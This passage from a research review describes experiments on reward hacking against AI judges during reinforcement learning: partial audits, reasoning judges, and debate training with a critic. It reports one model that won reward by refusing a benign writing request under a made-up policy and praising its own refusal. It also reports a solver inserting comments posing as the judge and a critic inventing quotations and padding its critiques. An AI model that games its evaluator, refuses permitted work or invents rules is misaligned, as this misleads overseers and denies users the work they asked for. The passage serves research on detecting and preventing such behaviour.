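Rentschler and Roberts then gave the single evaluator the correct answer for a random share of the problems. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This may be because the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to an answer being correct, which heavily penalized wrong answers that were caught. If the evaluator gives a wrong answer a 0.1% chance of being correct, the reward is about −7, compared with almost zero for an answer it fully accepts. By contrast, rare severe audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* were barely better than none. The 1% experiment would be worth repeating on harder tasks, because it's often possible to get a few reliable answers but not thousands.

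### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the true judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some scoring directly and others reasoning first. They then trained other language models against these Qwen3 judges.

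Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones let quality, as scored by gpt-oss-120b, peak higher and decline later. But the score eventually collapsed with all of these judges, including the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. It kept rising with reasoning judges of only 4 and 8 billion parameters. A fixed test would have favored the wrong judge, because the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (88 versus 86, where 100 is perfect agreement).

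The score rose without the answers getting better. When a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits of successful people, one trained model refused, citing a platform policy. It then added text marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned the request. It did much the same in all of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The trick still worked after gpt-oss-120b's instructions were rewritten to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public creative-writing benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter model scored 90% and outranked Gemini 2.5.

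*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes detecting exploitation by checking whether a training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls, a pattern that a constant bias in either judge can't produce. This test would not have flagged Liu and colleagues' model, because both scores rose. The curves measured by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues have the same weakness, because if the large model that stands in for the truth shares an error with the small ones, the decline will look later and milder than it is.

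Liu and colleagues also varied how long the judge reasoned. Judges that used an average of 43 tokens led to a worse decline than those that used 200, and judges that used 982 led to the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b. Those scores came from outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b, so the judges that reasoned longer may partly have learned to copy its blind spots. Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning led to the usual collapse. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reasoning made one judge more effective during training and another less effective, possibly because the second too readily accepted the explanations that came with the code.

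### Debate during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as a training method, whereas the debate experiments described earlier mostly tested how well a judge could decide between debaters that weren't learning from its verdicts. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved competition-style maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

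Without Bob, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. Alice learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than her mathematical skill did, perhaps because the same trick works on many problems.

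With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial accuracy for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak. Her peak was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%). Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap from 72.6%. The published statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point difference because they count repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. For tasks without an answer key, the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, since nobody would know when to stop training.

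Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. In some runs, Alice could also write a rebuttal to Bob's critique.

| Judge | Alice's solution only | With Bob's critique | With critique and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accuracy peaks, then falls | Accuracy peaks slightly higher and holds | No further benefit |
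| Weakened | Exploited fastest | Better, but less robust than the standard judge | Accuracy nearly matches the standard judge with a critique |

One more rebuttal therefore made up for most of what the judge lost when it could no longer work through the problem itself. This is one of the few experiments to vary both the judge's effort and the help it gets, and it suggests that one can partly replace the other. It also fits the earlier finding that extra rounds of debate add little for a judge that already has what it needs. The weakened judge still made more mistakes than the standard one. Its verdicts got worse at about the same rate but from a lower starting point, which suggests that accuracy depends more on how fast a judge deteriorates than on how good it is at first.

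It isn't clear why the rebuttal helped. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with accusations in bold and capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal.

Debate also let Bob exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also discuss similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. That work used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve.

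The critic has to be trained too, because in preliminary tests a fixed model worked no better as the critic than having no critic. Training both is slower, because only half of each batch trains Alice to solve problems and the researchers had to cut the learning rate by a factor of four.

A better critic may not be enough if the judge isn't persuaded by it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob became reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.
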